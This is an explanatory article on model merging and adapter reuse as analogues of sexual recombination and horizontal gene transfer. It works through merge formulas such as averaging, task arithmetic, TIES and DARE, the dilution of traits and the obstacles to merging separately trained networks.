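# Model merging and shared adapters as recombination among AI lineages

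## What are lineages and recombination among AI models?

Model merging combines the weights of two or more existing AI models into one model, usually without further training. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that are set during training and determine its behaviour. Developers also share adapters, which are small sets of weights that one developer trains and another attaches to a larger model. Both practices let a model acquire weights from more than one source, much as organisms can acquire genes from more than one source. Sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents, and in horizontal gene transfer an organism, most often a bacterium, takes up genes from another that is not its parent. Several researchers have proposed that the biological theory of these exchanges also describes populations of AI models. If they are right, the theory could help predict how a capability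 or flaw spreads from one model to others.

### Base models and their descendants

Developers create a base model through pretraining, a long and expensive process of training a large language model on an enormous body of text. Developers then make other models from it by fine-tuning, which means training a copy of the model further on a narrower set of examples, changing the copy's weights. All the models that descend from one base model form a model family. A lineage is a single line of descent within that family, with each model made from the one before.

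The Chinese company DeepSeek started one such family in December 2024 with DeepSeek-V3, a network of 671 billion weights. One fine-tuned child, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Another, DeepSeek-V3-0324, which DeepSeek (2025) released that March, answers more concisely. The company published the weights of both under the same permissive licence, which let outsiders combine them. A German consulting firm soon did, and *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting grandchild, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, which the firm built without any training.

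Much of DeepSeek-V3's network consists of blocks called experts, and a router activates 8 out of 256 of them for each token, or word fragment. This structure allows the Chimera to combine R1's routed experts with everything else from V3-0324, including the router. On a mathematics competition and a set of conversational questions, the Chimera scored about as well as R1 while producing about 40% fewer tokens. It seems to have R1's reasoning ability and some of V3-0324's brevity, though a handful of benchmarks is limited evidence about a model of that size.

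Reasoning ability and brevity are traits, meaning capabilities or tendencies that researchers can measure in a model's behaviour and that a descendant can inherit. Traits do not all pass in the same way. Klagges and colleagues also averaged the two parents at many ratios, and the reasoning score tended to rise smoothly with R1's share. Another R1 trait, closing its reasoning with a special marker, appeared almost all at once. Models usually produced the marker when R1's share was 0.504 or more and generally did not below that.

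R1's ancestry shows why a lineage has to be defined by weights. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, and an early stage of R1's training used text that R1-Zero had generated. A later stage started again from the V3 base weights. Any influence R1-Zero had on R1 therefore came through text, so R1-Zero is not R1's ancestor in the sense used here.

Other families are larger and have more branches. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One modest tree in their data starts from an IBM model and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. The IBM model has eighteen children, most of them compressed copies, and only two of the eighteen have children of their own. Without merging, each derivative in such a tree has one parent,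 which Laufer and colleagues liken to asexual reproduction.

The likeness is imperfect even there. They found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, whereas slow, random mutation should produce the opposite pattern. They conclude that changes between generations are fast and that many go in the same direction. Their stand-in for DNA was the descriptive data on each model's page, such as its licence, languages and intended task, so the result is good evidence about what developers declare but little evidence about how the models behave.

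### How organisms pass on genes

A gene sits at a particular position in the genome, called its locus. The alternative versions of a gene are called alleles. At one locus in the pea plant, for example, one allele gives purple flowers and another gives white. An allele's chance of reaching a descendant is very different under asexual descent, sexual recombination and horizontal transfer.

In asexual descent, the offspring receives a copy of the whole genome, so every allele reaches every child unless a mutation destroys it. If the chance of loss is μ per generation, the allele survives t generations along a line of descent with probability (1 − μ)^t. Successful combinations of alleles are also inherited intact. The drawback is that when useful alleles arise in two different individuals, their lineages compete, and no descendant has both alleles unless the same mutation happens twice.

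Sexual recombination can bring together alleles from different lineages, but it also breaks up combinations that work well. An animal has two copies of most genes and passes on one of them at random. An allele that a parent carries in a single copy has a one-half chance of reaching a given child, and a one-eighth chance of surviving three generations along a particular line if no other parent supplies it. A combination of alleles is even less likely to be passed on intact. If a parent's success depends on ten such alleles at loci that assort independently, a child receives all ten from that parent with probability (1/2)^10, about one in a thousand. In *Sex as an Algorithm*, Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016) compare the idea that sex exists to create excellent combinations to watching a man catch fish and toss them back, and concluding that he means to feed his family.

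In horizontal gene transfer, two bacteria can build a bridge between them and pass genes across it. Livnat and Papadimitriou count this as a form of sex, but the recipient keeps its own genome and adds a small piece to it. The donor usually keeps its copy, and the two cells can belong to different species. An allele's chance of becoming established depends on contact between the cells and on whether the gene works in the recipient. It then passes to the recipient's offspring by ordinary copying.

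In a sexual population of constant size, each parent has two children on average, so an allele carried in one copy leaves an average of 2 × ½ = 1 copy in the next generation. Shuffling alone does not make the allele more common; only selection or chance does. A horizontal transfer, by contrast, immediately turns one copy into two.

AI models break several of these rules. Fine-tuning resembles asexual descent in that the child begins with everything its parent had, but the new training can overwrite an old skill or add a new one that the next generation inherits. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, points out that this is the inheritance of acquired characters, which Lamarck proposed and biology rejected, but which is trivial when traits are stored in a file of weights.

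In merging, chance doesn't usually decide which parent supplies a gene. Whoever runs the merge sets each parent's share, can use more than two parents, and can cross a model with its own ancestor. The merge also leaves the parents unchanged, so if it preserves a trait, it adds a carrier to the population without removing one. In this respect, merging is closer to gene transfer between bacteria than to animal sex. But averaging may dilute the trait, as in the old theory of blending inheritance, in which a child is the average of its parents.

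### Where the comparison comes from

Computer scientists were studying sexual recombination before model merging existed. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland proposed genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions to a problem by mutating and recombining a population of candidates. These algorithms gained a large following, but computer scientists generally have the impression that they do worse than methods that use only mutation. Yet in nature, species that never exchange genes are rare and tend to die out. Livnat and Papadimitriou began working on this puzzle in 2006.

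Their answer, developed with several colleagues, is that the two kinds of reproduction favour different things. In an asexual population the best combination of alleles takes over. In a sexual one, selection favours alleles that do reasonably well in many combinations, a property they call mixability. When differences in fitness are small, the frequency xᵢ of allele i changes from one generation to the next in proportion to

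xᵢ × (1 + s·mᵢ),

after which all the frequencies are rescaled to add up to one. Here s is a small number that sets the strength of selection, and mᵢ is the average relative fitness of the allele across the combinations in which it currently occurs. Simons Foundation's *Why Sex* (2010) illustrates the difference with a simulation of two genes. One pairing, A1 with B1, is especially fit, while A2 and B2 are good mixers. A1B1 comes to dominate the asexual population. In the sexual population A2 and B2 win.

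Livnat and Papadimitriou wrote about organisms and search algorithms, not merging neural networks. If their result carried over, repeated merging would favour traits that survive being combined with many different traits over those that depend on one particular combination.

*Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) compares repeated merging to selective breeding, with users choosing parent models for their skills. Its measure of relatedness, model kinship, is the similarity between two models' weight changes from a shared base model. A value near 1 means that the models have changed in almost the same way, and a value near 0 means that their changes are unrelated.

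Hu and colleagues give an example from the family of Mistral-7B, a base model with about seven billion weights. Two fine-tuned descendants, neural-chat-7b-v3-3 and openchat-3.5-1210, had a kinship of 0.02 when a user merged them into CatPPT-base. Other users kept merging, and eleven generations later the parents of the newest model had a kinship of 0.98. Merges between such close relatives bring little improvement, and the researchers compare them to inbreeding.

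Gilestro, a life scientist at Imperial College London, published the fullest version of the comparison in September 2026. Gilestro tests predictions from the mathematics of population genetics in simulations, small neural networks and language models of up to seven billion weights. AI models from Anthropic wrote the code and ran the experiments under Gilestro's direction. The paper's table of correspondences between biology and AI separates results derived in a simple model or measured in trained models from untested hypotheses. Most of the language-model comparisons rest on three to five training runs each, so other groups need to repeat even the measured results.

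These works differ on what counts as a gene. Laufer and colleagues use the text on a model's page, and Hu and colleagues use the changes in its weights. Gilestro treats a capability, a fact or a way of behaving as the counterpart of an allele. Under this scheme, a skill that conflicts with nothing the model already does occupies a new locus, while two habits that cannot coexist, such as answering the same kind of question with "yes/no" or with "1/2", are rival alleles at one locus. Gilestro's choice suits questions about traits best because it refers to behaviour, but a behavioural "locus" corresponds to no known place among the weights, whereas a gene has a physical location in the genome.

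The table below sets out the correspondences that matter most for the spread of traits. All four are analogies still to be tested.

| Biology | AI models | Status | What a test has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual recombination | Merging the weights of two or more parents | Analogy to be tested | Whether the child has traits from each parent at useful strength |
| Horizontal gene transfer | Reusing an adapter on a model other than the one it was trained on | Analogy to be tested | Whether the trait works in the recipient, including one from another family |
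| Reproductive isolation, the inability of two lineages to produce viable offspring | A merge that works worse than its parents | Analogy to be tested | Whether separation alone causes the failure, or something more specific |
| Selection | Keeping or merging the models that score best on a benchmark | Analogy to be tested | Whether the chosen traits spread, and which unmeasured traits spread with them |

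The adapter row has the least support. Gilestro's table has no entry for horizontal gene transfer, even though the language models in those experiments store their skills in adapters. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) includes "horizontal transfer" in a similar table, but applies the term to techniques that spread between laboratories, such as new network designs and training methods. Each new model still has to be trained using these techniques, whereas an adapter carries the trained weights themselves.

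### A question that experiments can answer

Sexual populations can adapt faster than asexual ones because recombination brings together useful alleles from separate lines, an advantage known as the Fisher–Muller effect. This gives a reason to expect that exchange between AI lineages also speeds up change. An experiment to test this would start with two identical populations of AI models, each with a single model that has some trait. In the first population, developers only fine-tune, so each lineage descends separately. In the second, they fine-tune to the same extent but also merge models or pass adapters between them. Both populations need the same training data, since a trait can also spread because many developers teach it independently.

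The experiment tests whether exchanging weights brings a trait to more models, sooner, and across families, compared with separate descent. After each generation t, the experimenter calculates p(t), the share of models that are carriers, meaning that they score above a fixed threshold for the trait. The choice of threshold affects the result because a merge can pass on the trait to many descendants too weakly for any of them to count as carriers. A higher final p(t) in the population that exchanges weights would mean that exchange brought the trait to more models, and an earlier rise to some chosen level would mean that it did so sooner. To measure spread across families, the experimenter separately counts the carriers that share no base model with the original carrier.

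## How are two models' weights combined, and does the child blend or keep its parents' traits?

How much of a parent's trait survives a merge depends partly on which of several formulas developers use to combine the models' weights.

Suppose a base model has only three weights, (0.50, −0.20, 0.10). Fine-tuning one copy produces parent A, with weights (0.90, −0.20, 0.00). Fine-tuning another copy on a different task produces parent B, with weights (0.50, 0.40, 0.30). Subtracting the base from each parent leaves the changes that fine-tuning made:

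A: (+0.40, 0, −0.10)

B: (0, +0.60, +0.20)

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) calls this difference a task vector. Here weight 1 changed only in A, weight 2 changed only in B, and weight 3 changed in both parents, in opposite directions.

### Averaging and adding

The simplest merge takes the mean of each weight. For N parents with weights θ₁ to θ_N,

child = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N.

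Averaging A and B gives (0.70, 0.10, 0.15). Weight 1 had risen by 0.40 in parent A, and the child keeps only 0.20 of that. With N parents, a change found in only one shrinks to 1/N of its size, so with ten parents A's +0.40 would become +0.04.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, an image-recognition model, on the same task with different training settings. Every copy learned the task, so there was no trait held by only one parent for averaging to dilute. The best copy scored 80.4% and the average of all 72 scored 80.0%. A "greedy soup", which adds a copy to the average only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall, scored 81.0%.

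Merging specialists in different tasks is harder. Task arithmetic adds their task vectors to the base, each multiplied by a coefficient λ:

child = base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λ_Nτ_N.

If every λ is 1/N, this is plain averaging. If every λ is 1, the example gives (0.90, 0.40, 0.20). The child now gets the full changes to weights 1 and 2, while the opposing changes to weight 3 partly cancel.

Adding changes at full strength also has a drawback, because changes that the parents share add up. If ten parents have each raised a weight by 0.05, the child's weight rises by 0.50, ten times as much as in any one parent. Developers therefore usually set λ below 1. Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing on held-out data, and *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) recommends 0.4 when no such data are available. With eight parents, a λ of 0.4 keeps 40% of a change found in only one parent,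 while averaging keeps 12.5%.

Ilharco and colleagues tested adding task vectors on eight image-classification tasks. Models made from two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best model made from all eight kept 91.2%. The merged models probably kept so much accuracy partly because most of the task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, so overall they neither reinforced nor opposed one another much.

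Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, is a variant of averaging for two parents. If each parent's weights are drawn as an arrow from zero, the average of two arrows pointing in different directions is shorter than the average of their lengths. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, warn that this shrinkage can degrade a model. SLERP follows an arc between the arrows instead of cutting straight across. If Ω is the angle between them and α is B's share,

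child = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] × θ_A + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] × θ_B.

In the example, Ω is about 55°. With equal shares, both multipliers are about 0.565 instead of 0.5, and the child is (0.79, 0.11, 0.17). The larger multipliers enlarge every weight, including any that neither parent changed, so SLERP does not single out the changes that matter. Fine-tuning usually moves weights so little that the angle between two siblings is small. Both multipliers are then close to 0.5, and SLERP gives nearly the same child as averaging.

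### Resolving conflicts and dropping changes

Yadav and colleagues identified two ways in which parents interfere with each other in a merge. A change that matters to one parent is averaged with unimportant values from the others, and changes in opposite directions cancel. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector, keeping only its largest changes and setting the rest to zero.
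2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining changes and noting whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign, then multiply the result by λ and add it to the base.

Without trimming, and with λ = 1, TIES gives (0.90, 0.40, 0.30). Only A changed weight 1, so averaging leaves its +0.40 intact. At weight 3, the changes sum to +0.10, so the elected sign is positive, and TIES keeps B's full +0.20 and drops A's −0.10. When several parents change a weight in the same direction, TIES averages their changes, which prevents the buildup that addition causes.

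Trimming can remove a change that would otherwise have survived. If each parent in the example keeps only its largest change, the child is (0.90, 0.40, 0.10) and loses B's change to weight 3. Yadav and colleagues found that many such losses are harmless. Across eleven tasks, specialists that kept only the largest 20% of their changes performed about as well as the originals.

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", prepares task vectors for one of the other methods. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each change to zero with probability p and multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p). The expected size of a change τ is then

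(1 − p) × τ/(1 − p) = τ,

the same as before. With p = 0.5, A's +0.40 becomes either +0.80 or zero. In one possible draw, A keeps only its change to weight 1 and B keeps only its change to weight 3. Adding the results gives (1.30, −0.20, 0.50), and B's change to weight 2 has vanished.

Losses like that would ruin a model with three weights. In a large network, however, each artificial neuron adds up thousands of small contributions, and the random errors mostly cancel. If k equal changes contribute to a sum, the typical error as a share of their total is

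√(p / ((1 − p)k)).

For p = 0.9, this is about 95% with ten changes but 3% with ten thousand. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes in language models without much loss of performance, and up to 99% in a model with 70 billion weights. Without rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% noticeably hurt performance. The method also needs the changes to be small. It worked when fine-tuning had moved weights by less than about 0.002, but not when further pretraining had moved them by around 0.03.

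The table shows what each formula does to the example.

| Method | Child | A's +0.40 at weight 1 | Conflict at weight 3 (−0.10 and +0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (0.70, 0.10, 0.15) | Becomes +0.20 | Becomes +0.05 |
| SLERP, equal shares | (0.79, 0.11, 0.17) | Becomes +0.29 | Becomes +0.07 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | (0.90, 0.40, 0.20) | Stays +0.40 | Becomes +0.10 |
| TIES, no trimming, λ = 1 | (0.90, 0.40, 0.30) | Stays +0.40 | B's +0.20 wins |
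| DARE with p = 0.5, then addition | Varies with the draw | Becomes +0.80 or 0 | Varies; +0.10 on average |

A child can keep a parent's weight changes without keeping the trait they produced. Yadav and colleagues' specialists, trained from Google's language model T5-large, averaged 88.8% on their own tasks. Without any data for tuning, averaging the specialists' weights scored 59.6%, task arithmetic 73.5% and TIES 74.4%. On the smaller T5-base, TIES scored 69.7%, below task arithmetic's 73.2%. So even the methods that protect changes held by one parent lost much of the specialists' accuracy. One likely reason is that parent A's changes were trained to work alongside the base model's other weights, some of which parent B's changes alter in the child.

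### Jenkin's objection to blending

Averaging the parents' values for weight 1 resembles blending inheritance, which many nineteenth-century naturalists believed in. On this theory, a red flower crossed with a white one has pink offspring. In 1867 the Scottish engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that blending was a serious problem for Darwin's theory of evolution. A rare, favourable variant will almost always mate with an ordinary partner. Its offspring have half the advantage, its grandchildren a quarter, and after t such crosses the descendants have only (1/2)^t of it, so the advantage is diluted before natural selection can make the variant common.

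Repeated averaging also shrinks A's change at weight 1. If developers average A with a model that lacks the change, the +0.40 becomes +0.20. Averaging the child with another such model reduces it to +0.10, and a third round reduces it to +0.05.

Biologists eventually answered Jenkin with Mendel's discovery that organisms inherit discrete units, each passed on whole or not at all. After three generations, about one descendant in eight still has a rare allele and shows the trait at full strength, whereas under blending every descendant has one-eighth of the trait. The average is the same, but Mendelian inheritance leaves much more variation for selection to act on.

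Gilestro notes that later work showed Jenkin's arithmetic fails even under blending if mutation keeps producing the variant. The counterpart for AI models would be many developers independently fine-tuning the same trait into new models. Developers can also offset the dilution by giving the model that has the trait a larger share in the merge.

### When averaging leaves a rare item's chances unchanged

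Gilestro restates the problem in terms of model output, simplifying a model's knowledge to a list of items that each have some probability of appearing in a sample of that output. A child learns from n samples, and an item survives if it appears in at least one of them.

Suppose each of N parents independently holds a certain rare item with probability q, and a parent that holds the item produces it with probability p per sample. The child could take all its samples from one parent chosen at random, or from the average of all N parents' output distributions. According to Gilestro's proposition, the item has the same chance of surviving either way when it is rare enough.

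With one random parent, the chance of survival is

q × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] ≈ qnp, when np is much smaller than 1.

With the average, suppose K of the N parents hold the item. It then appears in each sample with probability Kp/N, so it survives with probability about nKp/N. Since K is qN on average, the result is again qnp. Having N parents makes it up to N times more likely that at least one holds the item, but averaging makes the item N times less frequent when only one does.

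Suppose there are four parents, each with a one-quarter chance of holding an item, and a child that learns from 200 samples. If a holder produces the item once in 2,000 samples, the item survives about 2.4% of the time, whether the child learns from one random parent or from the average of all four. If a holder produces it once in 20 samples, it survives 25% of the time with one random parent and about 65% of the time with the average. Averaging preserves common items more often because the child's samples include the item several times even after dilution.

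For rare items, then, averaging is no worse than having a single parent, but it gains nothing from the additional parents. Keeping each item at the highest strength found in any parent, which Gilestro calls a union, would raise the rare item's chance of survival in this example from 2.4% to about 6.5%. A union requires a way to check which parent's version is right.

### From outputs to weights

The proposition is about averaging outputs, but model merging averages weights, which is a different operation in a neural network. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another. Both weights are 0 in the base model and in parent B, so each outputs 0. Both weights are 1 in parent A, so it outputs x. Averaging the parents' outputs gives 0.5x, but averaging their weights makes each weight 0.5 and the output 0.25x, so the trait is weaker than the proposition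 implies.

The proposition therefore applies to weight averaging only by analogy, as Gilestro acknowledges. Both involve dilution to 1/N, but the effect on behaviour can be larger or smaller than that. In the DeepSeek merges, for example, R1's end-of-reasoning marker appeared almost all at once.

In practice the analogy may be closer than the tiny network suggests. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that when two task vectors are added to a base, the resulting model's internal features are approximately the sum of the features that each vector produces alone. This is weaker evidence about the model's final answers, since a small difference in features can change the answer.

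Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, tested dilution more directly. They merged three agents, specialised in coding, using software tools and remembering long texts. Other researchers had trained all three from one base of seven billion weights, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Yuan and Shi's team isolated the weight changes unique to one agent and added them to the base. Performance improved on that agent's own tasks, with almost no harm to the others. When they cut the same changes to a third of their size, as averaging three models would, performance on those tasks fell sharply.

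Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM) keeps a weight change whole if only one parent made it and averages changes that several parents made. The table gives the average of four scores in each area.

| Area | Base model | Specialist | Task arithmetic | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 32.3 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 41.9 |
| Tool use | 55.2 | 73.6 | 61.6 | 76.4 |
| Long-text memory | 58.6 | 78.9 | 71.1 | 76.2 |

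Task arithmetic lost much of what the tool and memory specialists had gained, and RAM recovered most or all of it. RAM's tool-use score even beat the specialist's, which bears on whether merging speeds up the spread of traits. Coding did not suffer under either method, probably because more than one parent had the skill. The memory agent scored 40.8 on the coding tests, slightly above the coding specialist. The coding agent had also changed only 3.2% of its weights, and at least one other agent had changed most of those weights too. This fits the idea that a merge mainly puts at risk the traits that only one parent has, although three agents are a small sample.

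DARE's results were less consistent. Applying it before task arithmetic raised the overall average for the three agents from 58.3 to 63.3, but for the tool and memory agents alone, it lowered the average from 74.2 to 66.9. Some of this inconsistency may be due to chance, since DARE drops changes at random.

### Averaging compared with routing

Routing avoids dilution by leaving every specialist intact and sending each input to the one suited to it. It is the practical form of Gilestro's union, in which the router selects the parent to rely on. However, the developer has to store all the specialists and needs a reliable way to choose between them.

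Gilestro compared routing with averaging on three families of tasks: list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. Each specialist was an adapter trained on one family and attached to the same seven-billion-weight base model. On deliberately hard tasks, averaging the three specialists produced a model that answered 41% of the questions correctly, the same as the best single specialist. Routing answered 50% correctly. These figures are means over three training runs with different random seeds, and routing was ahead in every run. Averaging did raise the score on the weakest task family.

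On easy tasks, routing had almost no advantage over averaging because the averaged model already scored 1.00 on two of the three families. The base model could do these tasks without much help, so the specialists' training had added little and diluting it did little harm. A weaker base of 0.5 billion weights still benefited from routing on the easy tasks, and an unrelated base of 1.7 billion weights benefited on the hard ones, where routing scored 0.33 and averaging 0.17.

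Gilestro explains the pattern by "headroom", the distance between the average's score and what the specialists would score together if every question reached the right one. This explains less than it seems to, because with a perfect router the advantage of routing equals the headroom by definition. The more useful finding is that headroom is large when the specialists know things that the base does not. A developer could estimate that before merging by comparing each specialist with the base on the specialist's task.

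*Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) also reports that routing consistently beat merging, even between models whose weights could be mixed without a large loss of performance. In the same study, grouping and merging 256 specialists into 10 kept much of the benefit with less overhead. Developers can therefore merge similar specialists and route between the rest.

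### Blends, discrete units and chromosomes

Averaging is the closest match to blending inheritance, and SLERP gives nearly the same result when the parents are closely related. Task arithmetic also blends when its coefficients add up to one. When both task vectors are added at full strength, the child receives everything both parents acquired, which has no close parallel in heredity. Developers can also subtract a task vector, whereas a parent cannot pass on the negative of a gene. When Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the vectors for eight image tasks, one at a time, average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on an unrelated test fell by less than three points.

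TIES and RAM are closer to inheritance in discrete units. Both can pass on one parent's change whole, and when parents change a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps only the changes in one direction. Both still average changes made in the same direction. DARE keeps or drops each change at random, which makes it look the most Mendelian. But a trait usually depends on many changes, so dropping most of them at random leaves the trait about as strong as before. Whether the trait is then diluted depends on the method DARE is paired with. Routing preserves traits most faithfully, but it keeps the parents as a collection instead of producing a child.

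These methods differ from chromosomal crossover, in which matching chromosomes line up and exchange stretches of DNA when an animal makes an egg or sperm cell. Genes close together on a chromosome usually stay together, which biologists call linkage. *USA* (2026), a paper on combining separately trained language agents, points out that with averaging and addition, each weight in the child depends only on the parents' weights at the same position. Weights that produce a trait together are therefore no more likely to stay together if they are neighbours. TIES and DARE also make their choices one weight at a time, although the cut-off for trimming in TIES depends on the whole task vector.

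DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera comes closer to crossover than any of these, because it has whole blocks of weights from one parent and the rest from the other. Weights within a block stayed together, as linked genes tend to. But its makers chose the blocks by their function in the network, whereas the points where chromosomes cross over vary from one egg or sperm cell to the next.

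## What prevents two models from being merged?

All the merges described so far combined models from a single family. Averaging models from different families usually produces a useless child, and some merges fail even within a family. The parents' weights may have different shapes, or they may have the same shapes but store matching skills in different positions. The parents may also have learned contradictory answers to the same questions. The cause of the failure affects how far a trait can spread, because developers can rearrange weights after training, but no rearrangement lets one model give two contradictory answers.

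### Different architectures

A network's weights form matrices, and developers can average two matrices only if both have the same number of rows and columns. The Pythia language models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same collection of text, often don't have matching matrices. Pythia-410M has 24 layers and represents each token as 1,024 numbers, whereas Pythia-1B has 16 layers and uses 2,048 numbers. Pythia-1.4B also uses 2,048 numbers but has 24 layers, so eight of its layers have no counterpart in Pythia-1B.

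Different token vocabularies can also prevent a merge, even when the two models' weights have the same shapes. A language model looks up each token in a table, and row 500 might stand for "cat" in one model and for a comma in another. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) limits its method for merging separately trained models mainly to those with compatible architectures, dimensions and token vocabularies.

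According to *Stitching for Neuroevolution* (2024), recombining networks with different architectures requires knowing which layers match and how to align what they represent. The paper investigates stitching, which feeds the output of a layer in one network into a layer of the other. A stitched network contains pieces of both parents instead of averages of their weights. Other researchers convert adapters from one architecture to another, which avoids combining whole models.

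### The numbering of hidden units

Two networks with the same architecture can store the same skill in different places. A network has hidden units between its input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the sum, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose a network has two hidden units and computes how far a number x is from zero. The first unit multiplies x by 1, the second multiplies it by −1, and the network adds the results:

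output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

The units produce 3 and 0 when x is 3, and 0 and 3 when x is −3. Swapping the two units gives a copy that computes the same function, but its incoming weights are (−1, 1) instead of (1, −1). Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), so merging the network with its reordered copy produces a network that outputs 0 for every input.

Rescaling causes a similar problem. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged. If both units in a copy are rescaled this way, averaging the copy with the original gives incoming weights of (5.5, −5.5) and outgoing weights of (0.55, 0.55). The child's answers are then about three times too large (5.5 × 0.55 ≈ 3).

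A layer of n units has n! possible orders. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate that a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent arrangements. Chance factors in training, such as the random starting weights, determine which arrangement a network ends up with.

Researchers in neuroevolution, who breed neural networks through mutation and crossover, had described this problem by 1989 and call it the competing conventions problem. In 2002, Stanley and Miikkulainen's *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* illustrated it with two equivalent networks whose hidden units are in the orders [A, B, C] and [C, B, A]. Crossing them can produce [A, B, A] or [C, B, C], which each repeat one unit and lack another. Some researchers had already given up crossover because of this problem.

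Stanley and Miikkulainen instead recorded when each part of a network first arose, and their crossover paired parts with the same origin. They compare this to how a protein called RecA lines up matching genes in the bacterium *E. coli* before they cross over. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) took a different approach, aligning the parents' neurons before crossover.

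Models fine-tuned from one base have a natural equivalent of those records in the positions of their weights. They all start with the base model's numbering of units, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to alter that order. A weight's position is therefore good evidence of its origin, which probably explains why developers can merge these models without aligning them first.

### Aligning separately trained networks

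To test whether two networks can merge, researchers mix their weights in varying proportions and measure the loss, a score for error, of each mixture. The loss barrier is the highest loss along the way minus the average loss of the parents:

barrier = max L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)],

where L is the loss and λ, the share of parent B, runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the parents are linearly mode connected, meaning that every mixture works about as well as they do. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually have this property. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, attribute it to the large part of their training that such models share.

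Ainsworth and colleagues tested whether renumbering could also connect networks with no shared training. Their fastest method keeps parent A fixed and reorders B's units to make B's weights as similar as possible to A's. Reordering one layer changes the best order for its neighbours, and finding the best order for every layer at once is computationally intractable. The algorithm therefore improves one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. It takes seconds to a few minutes and uses no training data.

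Alignment removed the barrier on handwritten digits. It did so on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only for networks with wide layers. It reduced the barrier by 67% on ImageNet, a larger collection. Ainsworth and colleagues also trained two networks on different, unbalanced parts of one image collection. After alignment, the averaged network had a lower loss on the whole collection than either parent, but it did not match a network trained on all the data.

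Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering could connect. Ordinary training does not seem to produce such solutions, so successful merging may depend on training as well as architecture. The failures with narrow networks suggested that reordering alone was not enough.

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, have more of these symmetries. Their attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, can swap places. Within a head, one matrix can change if another changes to compensate. The stream of numbers that passes from layer to layer can also be rotated, if every layer that reads or writes it is rotated to match.

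Li and Shen use all of these symmetries. They first match the units and heads by comparing weights, as Ainsworth and colleagues did. They then repeatedly mix the two models in a random proportion, measure the mixture's loss on a sample of text, and adjust the rotations and other continuous changes to reduce that loss. Both parents' internal coordinates change, but each parent still computes its original function.

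The second step was essential. Matching weights alone reduced the barrier between two Pythia-160M models only from 6.28 to 6.04, while the full procedure reduced it to 0.18. The table shows results for larger pairs on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Two 1.8-billion-weight models trained on different text | 7.50 | 0.55 |
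| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

A language model's perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for its next token. A barrier of 0.18 multiplies perplexity by about 1.2, and one of 1.53 multiplies it by about 4.6. The aligned Pythia-6.9B models therefore merge far better than the OLMo pair, despite their similar size.

These figures may be too favourable, because Li and Shen also used WikiText to learn the alignment. A mixture of nine parts of one Pythia-6.9B model to one part of the other had a perplexity of 16.2 before alignment and 9.7 after, which is better than either parent's score of about 13. The procedure seems to have adapted the mixture to Wikipedia's style as well as aligning the parents.

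The merged models also did much worse on other tests. One original Pythia-1B model answered 83.9% of a set of science questions correctly, while the aligned merge answered 64.4%. On another set of school science questions, the score fell from 56.7% to 37.2%. Longer training on more varied text might improve the alignment, but so far the procedure preserves general fluency better than specific abilities.

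Models from separate families can therefore become at least partly mergeable if they share an architecture. But the two Pythia parents were trained on nearly the same text, differing mainly in that one version had duplicates removed, so the experiment did not test whether a merge can pass on a skill that only one family has.

### Contradictory lessons

Alignment cannot remove the barrier between parents that have learned incompatible answers. Gilestro showed this with small image classifiers, aligned by both reordering and rescaling. For two networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, alignment reduced the barrier, here measured in error rate, from 0.04 to 0.001. When the networks had learned conflicting labels for the same images, alignment only reduced it from 0.502 to 0.497.

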